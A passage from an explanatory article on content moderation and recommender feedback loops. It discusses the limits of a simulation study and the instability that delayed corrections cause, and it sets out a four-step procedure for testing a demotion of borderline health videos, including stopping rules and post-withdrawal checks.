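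The simulation also gave the controllers the average effect of each action in advance, and those effects never faded. For instance, a warning made a user's later posts 10% less harmful on average for the rest of the simulation. On a real platform, nobody knows these effects so precisely. The simulation has no social network and no recommender that retrains on users' responses, so it can't show how a demotion would affect later rankings.

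The tests also didn't account for limits on review capacity. During the surge, the controllers took nearly twice as many actions as the strategy that matched actions to severity, and every action took effect immediately. The researchers show how to add costs and delays to the mathematics but didn't test either.

Delays can make a controller unstable. Suppose harmful views are ten units above target, and each week a platform corrects for the whole gap it measured the week before. The weekly gaps are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats. When the gap is negative, the platform is enforcing more strictly than it meant to and probably removing more harmless posts. If it corrects for only a quarter of the measured gap each week, the gaps are 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, and they continue to shrink smoothly toward zero. A platform with slow reviews or slow measurements should therefore adjust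 its rules gently.

Other simulations call for similar caution. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse. Their later study, described earlier, found the opposite by comparing the results differently, so a platform should test a simulation's predictions on real users.

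### A procedure for a planned intervention

Suppose a platform plans to demote borderline health videos for a randomly chosen group of users over four weeks. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Predict the loop's response.** Before starting, staff write down the effect they expect on the first day, after retraining and after the demotion ends. The loop model gives a rough estimate of the total loss of views. A much smaller loss could mean that people are finding the videos another way or that the demotion isn't working. Staff should also predict how people will adapt. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, recall that when Instagram restricted searches for content promoting self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, its promoters adapted and became more popular.

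2. **Tag the data.** The log should record each showing that the demotion affected or prevented, the reason, and the probability of showing the video with and without the demotion. Engineers can then leave the affected data out of training or give it a different weight. The platform should also keep a dated record of every other ranking change during the test.

3. **Set an end date and a stopping rule.** The platform might stop early if harmful views rise by more than 5%, or if more than 20% of a random sample of demoted videos turn out to be harmless. Frequent checks cause false alarms. With 28 independent daily checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 76%. Four weekly checks with a 1.25% chance each keep the total at 5% or less. Good early results aren't a reason to stop, because the model may not have retrained yet.

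4. **Check after withdrawal.** The platform ends the demotion on the planned date and follows both groups through at least two rounds of retraining. If the treatment group's views of the videos return to the control group's level at once, the demotion probably had little lasting effect. If they stay lower, engineers can retrain a copy of the model without the tagged data and use it for a random half of the treatment group. If views recover only in that half, the recommender had learned from the demotion. If they stay low in both, the users themselves may have changed, or the demotion may still be running by mistake.
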